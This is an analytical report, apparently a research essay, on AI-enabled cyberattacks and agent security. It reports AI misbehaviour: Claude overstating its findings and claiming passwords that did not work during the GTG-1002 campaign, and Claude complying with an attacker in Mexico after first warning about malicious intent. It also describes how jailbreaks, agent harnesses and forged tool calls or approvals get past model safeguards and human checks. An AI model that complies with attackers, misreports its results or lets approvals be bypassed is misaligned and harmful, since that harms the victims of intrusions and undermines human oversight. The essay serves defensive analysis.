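Lutnick's letter barely explained the decision. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted all foreign nationals. It did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Most of what is known about the government's reasons comes from officials' comments to reporters and a post on X by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump.

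The best argument for intervening is based on what Mythos, the model underlying Fable, can do. Kahn describes it as able to find several flaws on its own and chain them together, potentially into an entire attack. It was the first model to complete both of the simulated hacking exercises that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those skills. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* argued that if users could easily jailbreak those safeguards, the risk could be large enough that governments would intervene over any other technology that posed it.

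An official who heard that a small change of wording had defeated the safeguards could reasonably wonder what a determined attacker might get. Anthropic responds that a jailbreak can enter the safety margin without producing anything dangerous. It says Amazon's technique did only that, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. If that is right, asking for a fix may have worked because the request was so close to harmless, and the same wording would not get an attacker much further. A US official later told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but Axios reported no results from them.

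Officials also objected to Anthropic's conduct. Sacks said that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. A source close to Anthropic denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had refused to resolve the issue. An administration official complained that Anthropic had released Fable knowing it could be jailbroken. Anthropic had said at launch that this was possible, since it suspects that no company can currently prevent every jailbreak. It also says the government explicitly approved the release.

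Some officials had wanted controls before anyone reported a jailbreak. They had threatened Anthropic with them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with suspected links to China had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off a global telecommunications company's access when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A group linked to China was also reportedly suspected of having already used Amazon's technique. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* notes that the evidence for this was unclear, and that Anthropic said White House officials had never raised Chinese access with it.

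### What ended the standoff

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had dealt with the problem. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), told the company its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made further changes. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted the remaining controls.

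Anthropic says that the US lifted the export controls on 30 June and that Fable returned on 1 July. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) also quotes a letter from Lutnick, dated 30 June, telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model. Some websites, including corsummit (2026), wrongly say that Fable returned on 18 June.

The main technical change was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the software tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, so it is unclear how much protection this adds. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* adds that Fable can still find the flaws, and that a filter tuned to one known technique doesn't protect against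 undiscovered ones.

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary of the researchers' opinion, and it is hard to reconcile with the official's account of CAISI demanding further fixes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong in general but still wanted this gap closed.

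Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more. At launch it had reported that over 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the older model, a figure quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, but it gave no updated figure when Fable returned. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complains that defenders now get a weaker model for their everyday work, while attackers can use foreign models that US controls do not cover.

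### Did other security work lose out?

Much of the US government's AI leadership spent almost three weeks dealing with a jailbreak that exposed known and planted flaws. Lutnick's department led the technical talks, and officials from the Treasury, the NSA, the White House science office and the office of the national cyber director took part. One source told Axios that Washington held scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue. The earlier quarrels help explain the scale of the response, but the talks were largely about fixing the jailbreak.

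Jailbreaks continued to get attention after the models returned. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreak severity. The proposed criteria are how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock and has invited outside researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks.

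It is much harder to show that integration work lost resources as a result. The closest thing to direct evidence is that Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable's safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic does not say which teams they left, so it is unclear whether they had been working on permissions and credentials. They also moved before Amazon found anything, so the transfer was a response to the model's abilities, not to this jailbreak.

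Moussouris's complaint suggests another way jailbreak work could do harm. If the classifier interrupts people who are repairing software, some flaws will go unfixed longer, perhaps including flaws in the code that connects agents to other systems. This is plausible, but she gives no measurement of the delay, and most software flaws have nothing to do with agents.

Other evidence points the opposite way. An executive order of 2 June had already called for a federal clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, which Axios expected to handle reports of prompt injection as well as jailbreaks. By mid-July, Moussouris was writing about the launch of Gold Eagle, a White House clearinghouse meant to coordinate scanning and prioritize repairs across open-source software and critical infrastructure. The dispute evidently did not stop that work, though it might have slowed it. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security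 company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should focus on hardening systems instead of policing a model, but his recommendation is not evidence of where effort actually went.

### The two test questions

According to Anthropic, the technique unlocked something that the safeguards were meant to block as a precaution. A model that followed that rule perfectly would have refused the request however the user phrased it, and Amazon would have had no bypass to report. But it would also have refused many developers who wanted help with their own code. If Moussouris is right that the request was legitimate, a model with better rules would also have accepted it, and the government might still have objected.

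Correct software around the model would not have prevented the bypass, because the researchers supplied the code themselves and the model answered. Nobody stole a credential or used an agent with too many permissions. A reliable nationality check might have let Anthropic keep Fable running for Americans after the order arrived, but the order would still have locked out everyone else, including some of the company's own staff.

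## Jailbroken models used in real intrusions

Attackers have used jailbroken models in real intrusions, and those cases are the best evidence against the claim that jailbreak research is a distraction. There is no public evidence, however, that Amazon's technique for getting past Fable's safeguards has helped anyone break into a computer.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025 the company detected a spying operation being run through its own service and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

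GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside a framework the group had built. An operator entered a target, and several copies of Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them and sorted through stolen data. The operators misrepresented their purpose to the model. People made the larger decisions, such as when to move from scanning a network to attacking it and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person worked for two to ten minutes.

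Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of requests. At times these reached several operations per second, which is faster than anyone can type, so software was clearly sending them. The percentage is much less certain, because Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude and can't count the hours operators spent building their framework or checking results elsewhere. They probably checked a fair amount, since Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Anthropic says the attackers had to validate every result carefully, which is hard to reconcile with reviews that lasted ten minutes.

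The campaign went on long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved the classifiers it uses to spot hacking. The bans did not necessarily end the intrusions, because Anthropic found signs that GTG-1002 had already passed its access to some networks on to other teams.

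Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about this account. The report names no victims, does not explain the attribution to China, and omits indicators of compromise, which are traces such as server addresses that other defenders can search for on their own networks. Anthropic says it shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some people outside the company have presumably seen more. Anthropic's later threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists indicators for several other groups, but these don't help anyone check the GTG-1002 case.

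Anthropic had mixed incentives in reporting this. Admitting that spies used its product is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the product is, and the report goes on to recommend AI for defence. I find it credible that a group got Claude to take part in real break-ins, but I treat the 80% to 90% figure as the company's own rough estimate.

### The theft of Mexican government data

The Israeli startup Gambit Security discovered a second case, reporting in February 2026 that someone had used Claude to attack Mexican government agencies. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, says that the attacker used the chatbot to find weaknesses in government networks and work out how to automate the theft. According to the part of the story quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*,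 Claude at first warned the user about malicious intent but eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts.

Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* reports that the attacker sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and used a second commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to analyse the stolen data. The attacker reportedly stole 150 gigabytes, including about 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so that total presumably includes companies, dead taxpayers or duplicates.

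Other numbers changed as the investigation went on. Early accounts described about a month of activity affecting ten agencies and a financial institution. Gambit published a follow-up technical report in April. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which summarises the report, describes a campaign against nine agencies from December 2025 to mid-February 2026.

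Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*. Gambit Security also had a reason to make the breach sound serious. Its announcement, *Prevention has lost its edge. Resilience is the winning play* (2026), reads partly as marketing, and news of the company's funding came out at about the same time.

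An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts the theft as real despite the denials. However, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) labels its explanation as AI-generated, and that explanation relies on the same findings. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tracked related activity and cites Gambit's work, which somewhat supports the story but doesn't confirm how much was stolen. Claude's involvement is better supported than the size of the theft, because Anthropic investigated the claims and acted on them.

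### Whoever runs the agent chooses its limits

Least privilege, sandboxes and approval steps protect a company from its own agent only if whoever runs the agent wants that protection. The attack group GTG-1002 wanted its agents to reach as much as possible and built software to connect Claude to hacking tools. It also had people approve the most important steps, as is commonly recommended for keeping agents safe, but these approvals gave the group better control of the attack.

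In cases like these, the attacker controls the harness, so any defence has to come from somewhere else. Which defences are available depends on where the model runs.

| Who runs the agent | Where the model runs | Who can limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| A company, for its own work | On the developer's servers | The company, through permissions and isolation; the developer, through refusals, classifiers and account monitoring |
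| An attacker | On the developer's servers | The developer, by the same means; the victim, through its own security |
| An attacker | On the attacker's computers | The victim; the developer only through refusal training that the attacker has not removed |

In the second row, the developer still receives every request, whichever harness sends it, so it can train the model to refuse, run classifiers on the traffic and close accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking the cyber-related parts of its usage policy, which it found through automated safeguards and staff investigations. Monitoring can catch patterns that no single request reveals, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, but it is slower than a refusal, and GTG-1002 had already breached victims by the time it was stopped.

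Stolen API keys make monitoring harder still. An API key is a credential that lets software use a model, with the use billed to the key owner's account. According to Anthropic, thieves can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense, and their activity appears to come from the owner. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen keys. The attacker's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of real customers.

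Integration failures contribute directly to the misuse of models when customers leave keys in public code, phone apps and software containers, where attackers constantly search for them. If customers protected their keys better, it would help developers enforce their bans, but it would do little to stop attackers who open their own accounts.

### Would the attackers have managed anyway?

Someone who thinks jailbreaks get too much attention could reply that the victims had ordinary security problems. Anthropic largely agrees about the facts. Its September 2026 report describes cyber operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and none depended on a technique new to defenders. The attackers used stolen credentials, phishing, exposed services and unpatched devices. GTG-1002 likewise relied mostly on open-source tools that security testers use every day.

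But those weaknesses existed before the models did. Many organisations escaped attack partly because breaking into each one took hours of skilled work, and a model can now do much of that work cheaply. The hacktivist with the stolen keys got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Another group went from one stolen developer's credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic reported both figures, and nobody has measured how the same attackers would have done without a model. Anthropic also says that people directed every step in several of the most serious breaches, so a highly automated attack isn't necessarily more harmful.

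Some cases in the September report may not have involved a jailbreak either. Anthropic describes what the attackers did with Claude but often doesn't say whether the model had refused anything first. Some of the requests may have looked like routine programming. Cases like that are a stronger argument for account monitoring than for research on refusals.

A stronger reply is that attackers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. There is then no classifier checking the traffic and no account to ban. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated attackers may already avoid Anthropic's monitoring by using other providers or open models.

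*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) showed that open models can do some of this work. It describes a laboratory prototype of ransomware in which a language model writes the malicious code during the attack. The researchers tried two models and used no special jailbreak. The larger model refused 68% to 86% of requests in the task that involved extracting data and far fewer in the others, while the smaller never refused. The prototype attacked test systems, so the results don't show that either model could have replaced Claude in a campaign like GTG-1002's.

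Attackers' behaviour suggests that many still prefer commercial models. Criminals steal keys, trade them through brokers and set up fake resellers to collect more. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. Attackers would be unlikely to go to this trouble if a free open model worked as well. But Anthropic sees only the attackers who chose Claude, so those satisfied with an open model would not appear in its reports.

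I think refusals and monitoring mostly delay attackers by keeping them away from the most capable models, which helps only while those models are ahead of the ones anyone can download. How much the delay helps depends on the size of that gap and on whether victims use the time to fix their systems.

Anthropic reports that none of these cyber operations used Fable or Mythos, and credits safeguards that greatly reduce the models' ability to do harmful cyber work. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable was released in June and then suspended, which gave attackers only about two months with it in the period the report covers.

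### Refusals inside coding agents

Both GTG-1002 and the attacker in Mexico used Claude Code rather than an ordinary chat window. If models refuse less often inside agents, safety tests done in chat will make them look safer than they are. Researchers have tested for this effect in several experiments.

*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with openly malicious programming requests, first directly and then through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. An attack counted as successful when another model judged the resulting code harmful. Success rates were higher through OpenHands for six of the seven models. Llama 3 8B rose from 35% to 72.5%, DeepSeek-R1 from about 43% to 64%, and OpenAI's o1 from 10% to about 19%. The paper reports an average increase of 1.6 times, which is the mean of the seven models' ratios. The average success rate rose less steeply,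 from about 31% to 45%.

GPT-4.1 was the exception, falling from 34% to 15%. Its agent often stopped to ask for clarification, which nobody could give in a fully automated test.

Judging by the logs, the other models seem to have complied because the harness automatically told them to continue after they first refused. A model would then start planning and end up writing the code as an educational example. A company that runs its own coding agent could change the harness so that a refusal ends the task, but an attacker would not.

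Saha and colleagues also varied what the agent found in its working folder. With an empty folder and a mix of open and disguised requests, the average success rate across six models was 58%. It rose to 71% when the folder held one unfinished malicious file and 74% when it held a whole unfinished project. Only 4% of attempts in the single-file test produced harmful code that ran without errors, compared with 31% with the unfinished project. Adding an instruction to check for harm before starting cut compliance by roughly 19 to 43 percentage points in four of the five models tested and barely changed it in the fifth. The models were from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

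In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested newer models in GitHub Copilot, a product that many programmers use. Between April and June 2026, they gave 204 harmful requests to each of two Anthropic models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two Google models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), for a total of 816 attempts. Only 8 succeeded when the researchers asked in the chat panel, and only 8 when they presented the request as a single coding task. When they made the same requests part of a long programming job, all 816 succeeded, and two experts confirmed each result.

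The equal scores in the first two conditions suggest that a coding tool alone does not weaken refusals and that the long series of steps was responsible. But the long job was also a deliberate attack, while the other conditions used plain requests, so the study doesn't separate the effect of working inside an agent from the effect of a good jailbreak. The models also only wrote harmful text into code files and did not break into any systems.

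The most recent comparison covers science agents rather than coding agents. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, both alone and inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They tried direct requests and an automated attack that rewords each request based on the model's earlier answers.

| Model | Largest rise on direct requests | Automated attack, model alone | Automated attack, inside a harness |
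|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70 points | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 points | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 18 points | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | None | 2% | 8–30% |

A harness could make GPT-5.2 answer a direct request that it would otherwise refuse, but none of the five harnesses did so with GPT-6-Luna. The automated attack still did better against GPT-6-Luna inside every harness than against the model alone. The test used only 50 requests, so each one counts for two percentage points, and Lee and colleagues ran the automated attack only once because of its cost. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and no chemist checked whether they would work. The researchers don't know which part of a harness causes the change.

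Safeguards on some of the newest models do operate inside coding agents. *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents in restricted environments, found that Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 sometimes stopped a run inside Claude Code with a safety notice. Safety interventions occasionally stopped harmless work too. In control runs, where the environment allowed every task, they caused 18 failures in 1,335 runs (1.3%) among the affected combinations of model and agent.

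Models from 2026 still show the effect, mainly when someone is actively attacking them. The simpler failure, in which a model refuses a plain request in chat but accepts it inside an agent, seems to be fading in the newest model Lee and colleagues tested. Both findings are a reason to test refusals inside agents and over long tasks, the sort of jailbreak research Rando welcomed.

### What would have stopped these breaches?

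A perfect model would have refused the attacker in Mexico. Claude had already warned about malicious intent, so it evidently had enough information to refuse, but it complied when the user persisted. GPT-4.1 would also have needed to refuse, and even then the attacker could have tried to continue by hand.

GTG-1002 is harder to judge because, according to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation and Claude did not have the wider context. Even a model that followed its rules perfectly might have helped with some of those tasks, since security firms attack their clients' systems to test them. If Anthropic had told Claude to refuse all such work without proof of permission, it would probably have stopped the campaign, but it would also have turned away honest testers who couldn't supply the proof.

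Nothing in either account suggests that Anthropic's software leaked a credential or gave Claude access that its user had not intended. Building Claude's connections to other systems more carefully would not have helped, though faster monitoring might have ended both campaigns sooner.

Correct software on the victims' side would probably have prevented most of the break-ins, because the attackers needed flaws to exploit and credentials to steal. But the victims were not running the agents that attacked them, so these ordinary security failures would have remained even if every company had given its own agents the right permissions. The hacktivist's campaign was different because it used keys that other Anthropic customers had exposed in public software containers. Those customers could have denied the attacker that access by keeping their keys private.

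## Breaches and flaws in which no model was fooled

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent, and used them to copy customer data from hundreds of organisations. They did not need to trick Drift's model or even send it a message, whereas the hacktivist who used stolen API keys still needed Claude to carry out the attacks.

### The theft through Drift

Companies put Drift on their websites to chat with potential customers. Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams, bought Drift in 2024. According to The Record, companies typically connect Drift to other systems, including data they store with Salesforce, a large provider of customer databases, to keep track of these contacts.

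A customer makes such a connection by authorising Drift through OAuth, a standard for giving apps access tokens. Anyone who holds a token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. BTW Media points out in an analysis of the case that a company can require two-step login for all its staff and still lose data this way, because an app presents its token without a person logging in.

Google's threat researchers published the first detailed account, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It reports that a group Google calls UNC6395 used Drift's tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August. The thieves counted the customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a database and exported large volumes of records. They then searched their copies for passwords and keys to other services, such as Amazon Web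 Services (AWS). Google thinks these credentials were the main target. Support cases can contain them because people paste passwords into messages when something breaks.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace. Salesloft said at first that the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce, but on 28 August Google confirmed that the group had also used tokens from Drift's email feature to get into a very small number of Google Workspace mail accounts. Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token connected to the product as potentially compromised.

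According to Salesloft's *Trust Center* page, an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a site for storing source code, between March and June 2025. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows, then entered the cloud environment that Drift rented from AWS and took the customers' tokens. Mandiant, the security firm that Salesloft hired to investigate, dates the intrusion from 22 March to 5 September. It therefore continued for about two weeks after the companies revoked the tokens, until the day Salesloft took Drift offline.

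The two accounts fit together well, but they are not independent. Google owns Mandiant, and Salesloft mostly summarises what Mandiant found.

The number of victims is uncertain. Google told The Hacker News (2025) in August that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. In September, The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact. Some of the others probably kept quiet, and some may have had a Drift connection that nobody used. The damage varied. According to *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website that collects victims' statements, HackerOne lost some of its Salesforce records but no data about its customers' security flaws. Workday said the thieves did not reach the systems it runs for customers.

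Salesloft has still not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reported in September 2025 that the company had also not explained how the intruder moved from GitHub to AWS, or why the tokens were stored there. According to Salesloft's later summary, the intruder searched for stored secrets and took some, along with code, and investigators replaced secrets they found in the code during the clean-up. One of those secrets may have given the intruder access to Drift's cloud environment, though Salesloft does not say so.

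According to SecurityWeek, Salesloft said the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. That may be true of the chatbot's code, but Drift's cloud environment held many customers' tokens in a form that a thief could steal and use.

### Was it an AI failure?

Sources differ on whether they describe the theft as involving AI. The Hacker News called Drift an "AI chat agent", and BTW Media cites an alert in which FINRA, a US financial regulator, described an AI supply-chain attack. Google's researchers just called Drift a third-party application.

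BTW Media argues that the AI label made no difference, because an analytics tool or a marketing program with the same tokens would have been just as dangerous. For example, Salesloft's main product, which helps sales staff manage calls and email, had a separate connection to Salesforce, and Salesforce cut it off as a precaution during the investigation. If the intruder had stolen the tokens for that connection instead, the theft would have gone much the same way.

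One argument for still counting Drift as an AI incident is that AI may increase the demand for connections to company data, as BTW Media suggests, and more connections mean more tokens to steal. This seems plausible in general, since a chatbot gives better answers when it can read customer records. But Drift is weak evidence for it, because ordinary sales software needs the same records, and none of the accounts shows that customers gave Drift more access because it used AI.

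A practical test is whether the incident would have happened the same way if an ordinary program with the same access had replaced the agent. If so, AI was incidental to it. By that standard, the Drift theft was a breach at a company that sells AI, and we can learn little about AI from it.

The classification affects how much critics of jailbreak research can make of the case, because the more ordinary the theft looks, the less it shows about how AI security researchers should spend their time. If critics count it, they can cite a theft from hundreds of organisations that no improvement to a model could have prevented. But the people who could have prevented it were Salesloft's engineers and, to a lesser extent, the staff who manage connected apps at its customers, and the published accounts don't suggest that concern about jailbreaks distracted any of them.

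### Attacks on Langflow servers

Langflow is more closely connected to AI. It is an open-source tool, now owned by IBM, for building agents from ready-made parts with little code. Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity (2026) explain in *Same Target, Different Playbooks* that attackers want to get into Langflow servers because the servers often hold keys to systems with sensitive data and have computing power worth stealing. Langflow also lets users share what they build with outsiders, which makes its servers more likely to be reachable from the internet. According to the security company Field Effect, an intruder might reach databases and cloud services, among other things, from a Langflow server.

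The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of software flaws for which it has evidence of attacks. By August 2026 it had added six flaws in Langflow. The table lists each flaw by its CVE number, a public reference that security staff can look up. The table's dates and categories come from Reiter and colleagues.

| Flaw | What was wrong with the server | Added by CISA |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | It offered a critical function without requiring a login | 5 May 2025 |
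| CVE-2026-33017 | It ran program code sent by strangers | 25 March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | It did not properly check where requests came from | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-55255 | It trusted an identifier that users could change to get at things they had no right to | 7 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-0770 | It loaded functions from a source it should not have trusted | 21 July 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | It ran program code sent by strangers | 4 August 2026 |

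Web developers have long known about all of these mistakes. Several of them let an attacker run code on the server. A tool for building software has to run code for its users, so failing to check who is making a request can lead to serious damage. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, notes that in the March case the server also ran the code without a sandbox to contain it.

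The security company Sysdig saw attacks using the March flaw within about 20 hours of Langflow's public warning, according to VPNCentral's *Critical Langflow flaw was exploited within 20 hours*. Nobody had published attack code by then, but the warning contained enough detail for attackers to write their own. The intruders then collected the settings where servers often keep passwords and keys. GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, lists CISA's deadline for fixing the flaw as 8 April, more than three weeks after the warning.

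CISA's entries are good evidence that someone used these flaws in real attacks, but they don't show how much harm the attacks did. Field Effect notes that neither IBM nor CISA had named an attacker or published details of the campaigns, and GCVE lists any use of the March flaw in ransomware attacks as unknown. For the flaw in the last row of the table, the official warnings from CISA, Singapore and Thailand probably all rest on CISA's evidence. Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026) cites only CISA's catalogue, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) passes on CISA's decision.

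VulnCheck, which employs Reiter and his co-authors, has a longer list of 12 exploited flaws, 11 of them added in 2026. The company sells this kind of information, so it benefits when the list grows. It also ran a more informative test, putting real, vulnerable Langflow servers online as decoys and watching what happened.

One decoy went online on 12 May 2026, and eight days later an attacker was typing commands on it. Over the following weeks, the attacker installed remote-access software and ran a program that took about 20 seconds to collect the server's credentials and send them out. Another attacker got into a decoy through the missing login check that CISA had listed almost a year earlier. That attacker mined cryptocurrency, switched off the server's audit log and began scanning for other targets. VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks on its decoys through three of the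 flaws. The figure mainly reflects the volume of automated attacks, because nobody updates a decoy after the first break-in.

VulnCheck does not describe either attacker trying to influence a model. One wanted credentials and the other computing power, and an ordinary automation server with the same flaws and stored keys would have suited them equally well. Still, Langflow exists to connect models to other systems, so its flaws are much more directly integration failures than a break-in at Salesloft's GitHub account is.

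### A database flaw in an agent's memory

Security researchers found similar mistakes in LangGraph, an open-source framework for agents. LangGraph saves an agent's progress at each step so that the agent can resume after an interruption or a developer can inspect its history. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) describes two flaws in the saving process that an attacker could combine to run commands on the server.

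One flaw was SQL injection, the old problem that David C compares with prompt injection. If an application let users filter an agent's history, an attacker could write a filter that changed the command LangGraph sent to its database and made a false saved step appear in the results. The other flaw was in the code that turned saved data back into program objects. It didn't check the data carefully enough and could run a function the attacker had chosen.

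Porat, who works for the security company Check Point, reported the flaws to LangGraph's developer, LangChain, on 19 November 2025. LangChain fixed the SQL injection three weeks later, which was enough to stop the attack, and fixed the second flaw in March 2026. It also fixed related weaknesses with parameterised queries, which have no equivalent for prompt injection.

LangGraph has more than 50 million downloads a month, but far fewer systems were at risk because the attack worked only if a team ran it on its own servers, used one particular type of storage and let outsiders supply the filter. Porat found a related injection flaw in a second type of storage. LangChain's hosted service used a different database and was not vulnerable. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), an essay on these findings, adds that the public advisory for the second flaw reported no known attacks. LangGraph's flaws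 were demonstrated but, unlike Langflow's, have no known victims.

Porat and his colleague Shahar Tal presented these and other findings, 11 flaws in six agent frameworks in all, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Tal said most were of old types, though some of the attacks also involved planted text. Check Point argues that old flaws become much more dangerous inside agent frameworks because they have so much access. That depends on the server, since an intruder gains far more from an agent that holds a company's cloud keys than from one that only looks up train times.

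The essay concludes that prompt injection deserves the attention it gets but "was never the whole system". This is more moderate than the complaint that jailbreaks get too much attention.

### Tool calls that no model made

At the same conference, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, who founded a company called Stealth, presented a weakness they call CoreBreak, which could exist only in software built around a model. They found versions of it in products from AWS, Google and Vercel, which makes tools for web developers.

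The harness of the sales manager's email agent recognises a tool call by its format, which does not prove that the model wrote it. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the affected products accepted data formatted like a model's tool call without checking that a model had issued it. An attacker who could get such data to the right place could choose a tool and have the harness run it. In several of the attacks, the model never ran.

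The attacker needed a different starting point for each product. The scores are out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, a standard severity scale.

| Product | What the attacker needed first | Score | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore | A login that allowed requests to the agent | 8.6 | AWS changed its servers by 31 July 2026 |
| Google Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python | A way to add or alter events in the agent's saved session | 9.3 | Version 2.5.0, released 16 July 2026 |
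| Vercel's harness packages for the coding agents Codex and OpenCode | Untrusted code already running in the agent's Linux sandbox | 6.3 | New versions of both packages, released 10 July 2026 |

CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) lists the AWS flaw with a score of 8.1 because the Croatian agency uses an older version of the scale.

AWS's service let a caller write a tool call into a request and then ran that call. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), the caller could use only the tools a customer had already given the agent, so an attacker could not exploit an agent with no tools. AWS now rejects such requests before they reach the part of the harness that runs tools, and customers did not need to act.

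The repair did not protect developers who run Strands themselves. Strands is AWS's open-source software, and according to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS built the service on it. The Hacker News checked on 5 August and found that Strands would still run a tool call in the latest message without going through the model. An April proposal described this risk and would have removed the shortcut, but the project closed it in June without adopting it. The researchers report that AWS considers this the customer's responsibility. AWS has added a documentation page advising developers not to build an agent's message history from anything outsiders can shape. An application that follows this advice is safe from this attack, but each developer has to know about the danger, whereas a change to Strands would have protected them all.

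Google's ADK lets developers require a person's approval before a sensitive tool runs. An attacker who could tamper with the saved session could forge that approval, without the software ever asking a person, because the software did not check whether the approval matched the original request. Google fixed a second flaw in the same release. In an optional mode for resuming interrupted work, the software treated tool calls written by a user as genuine.

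At Vercel, the fault was in a relay that passed tool requests from the sandbox to the computer outside it. The relay accepted requests from any program whose command line contained the location of an approved helper. Malicious code inside the sandbox, perhaps hidden in a package the agent had installed, could therefore use the relay to look up secrets or publish software. Vercel's new version requires a one-time authorisation for each request, tied to a tool call by the model that the relay has detected.

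Vercel had fixed a similar problem on 10 June, when it strengthened its software against forged approvals. It credited Claude and Anthropic's security team, and Ingber and Ivgi attribute the discovery to Anthropic's Mythos under Project Glasswing. Two days after the fix, Anthropic shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This is only one fix, but it supports Moussouris's complaint that restricting capable models slows down defenders, who in this case were repairing the sort of software that critics of jailbreak research want repaired.

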